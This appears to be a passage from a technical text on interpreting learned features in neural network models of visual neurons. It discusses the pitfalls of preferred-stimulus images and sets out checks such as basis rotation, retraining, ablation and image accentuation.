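Preferred-stimulus images, a popular way to describe a feature or neuron, show where the response is highest, but two neurons with the same preferred image can respond differently to other images. Suppose images of fixed contrast contain an amount $e$ of an edge and an amount $b$ of brightness, with $e^2 + b^2 = 1$. One neuron's response is $e$, and another's is $e - |b|$. Both respond most to a pure edge. When the image contains equal amounts of both, the first neuron's response is about 0.71 and the second's is 0.

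A complex cell's preferred image is a set of stripes in one position, although every other position would work as well. Running the search again from different noise can reveal this. But *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that, for some features, the search often returned the same hybrid image, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, wherever it started. The hybrid suggests that the feature responds to several kinds of image, but it doesn't show which kinds occur in real photographs.

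The lowest responses can be informative too. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes many neurons in visual cortex by both their most and their least activating images. Between these extremes, the response changes roughly linearly. Such a neuron's response therefore indicates a position on a scale between two features, though the top images alone would make it look like a detector for one.

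Averaged kernels hide variation between neurons. In the linear simulation by Klindt and colleagues, each kernel resembled the average filter of one type. Suppose half the filters in a group lie 30 degrees to one side of the average and half 30 degrees to the other. A kernel that points along the average explains 75% of the variance of every neuron's response to white noise, but no neuron has that filter. The kernel could look clean and be easy to name, and we wouldn't know that the group consisted of two smaller ones.

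An L1 penalty can hide this variation too. If there are enough data, we can look for it by refitting each neuron's filter without the penalty and plotting the filters around the shared kernel. A tight cluster supports treating the neurons as one group, while two clumps or an even spread would count against it.

### Checks on a learned feature

Rotating the basis tests whether a description is specific to the learned axes or applies to the whole space. We mix the features at random, adjust the readout so that the predictions stay the same, and repeat the scoring. de Varda and colleagues averaged over ten random rotations and also searched for the best one, which shows how much improvement is still possible. If random mixtures are as easy to describe as the original features, the labels aren't evidence for those features in particular.

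Changing the penalty and the number of features tests whether a feature is a product of the model's settings. This check would expose the right-hand-pixel kernel, [0, 1], from the start of the section. Retraining with the same settings would keep finding it, but if the model had a third kernel, the neurons' own three filters would have the lowest penalty and [0, 1] would disappear. A feature that survives a range of settings could still be wrong, but it wouldn't depend on one choice of settings.

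Retraining with a new random seed tests whether a feature returns. A score that stays the same when features are mixed, such as the covariance-based distance between neurons, is preferable for this comparison. If the predictions also differ between runs, the runs differ in more than their choice of basis.

Unseen units can be used to test both the subspace and the axes. If a frozen core predicts new neurons well, as it did for Ecker and colleagues, the subspace generalises. To test the axes, we could fit the new neurons' weights with an L2 penalty and check whether those weights are more concentrated on the learned features than on rotated ones. The learned features would have a clear advantage if the neurons come in one-hot types, but no real advantage if they are spread evenly around a circle. Consistent signs among the new neurons' weights would be further evidence for the learned axes.

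Intervening is the most direct test of correspondence, but what we change matters. In an artificial network, we can set a feature to zero and measure which outputs get worse, as *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) does for image classifiers. Removing random directions of similar strength gives a baseline. A selective effect shows that the network relies on the feature, although removing a mixture of features might have an equally selective effect.

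The easiest way to intervene on a brain is to change the image shown. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses models of neurons in inferotemporal cortex to alter images along the direction each neuron supposedly encodes. This is a demanding test of a model's predictions, and models that score similarly on ordinary photographs can fail it in different ways.

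But we can't use new images to choose between two bases that give the same prediction for every image. If we brighten only the right-hand pixel in our example, both types that use the [0, 1] kernel respond as predicted, but they would respond the same way even if no cell computed that kernel. To find out whether one does, we would have to record from or silence the cells that feed these neurons. The direct recordings from bipolar cells in the salamander retina were evidence of this kind.
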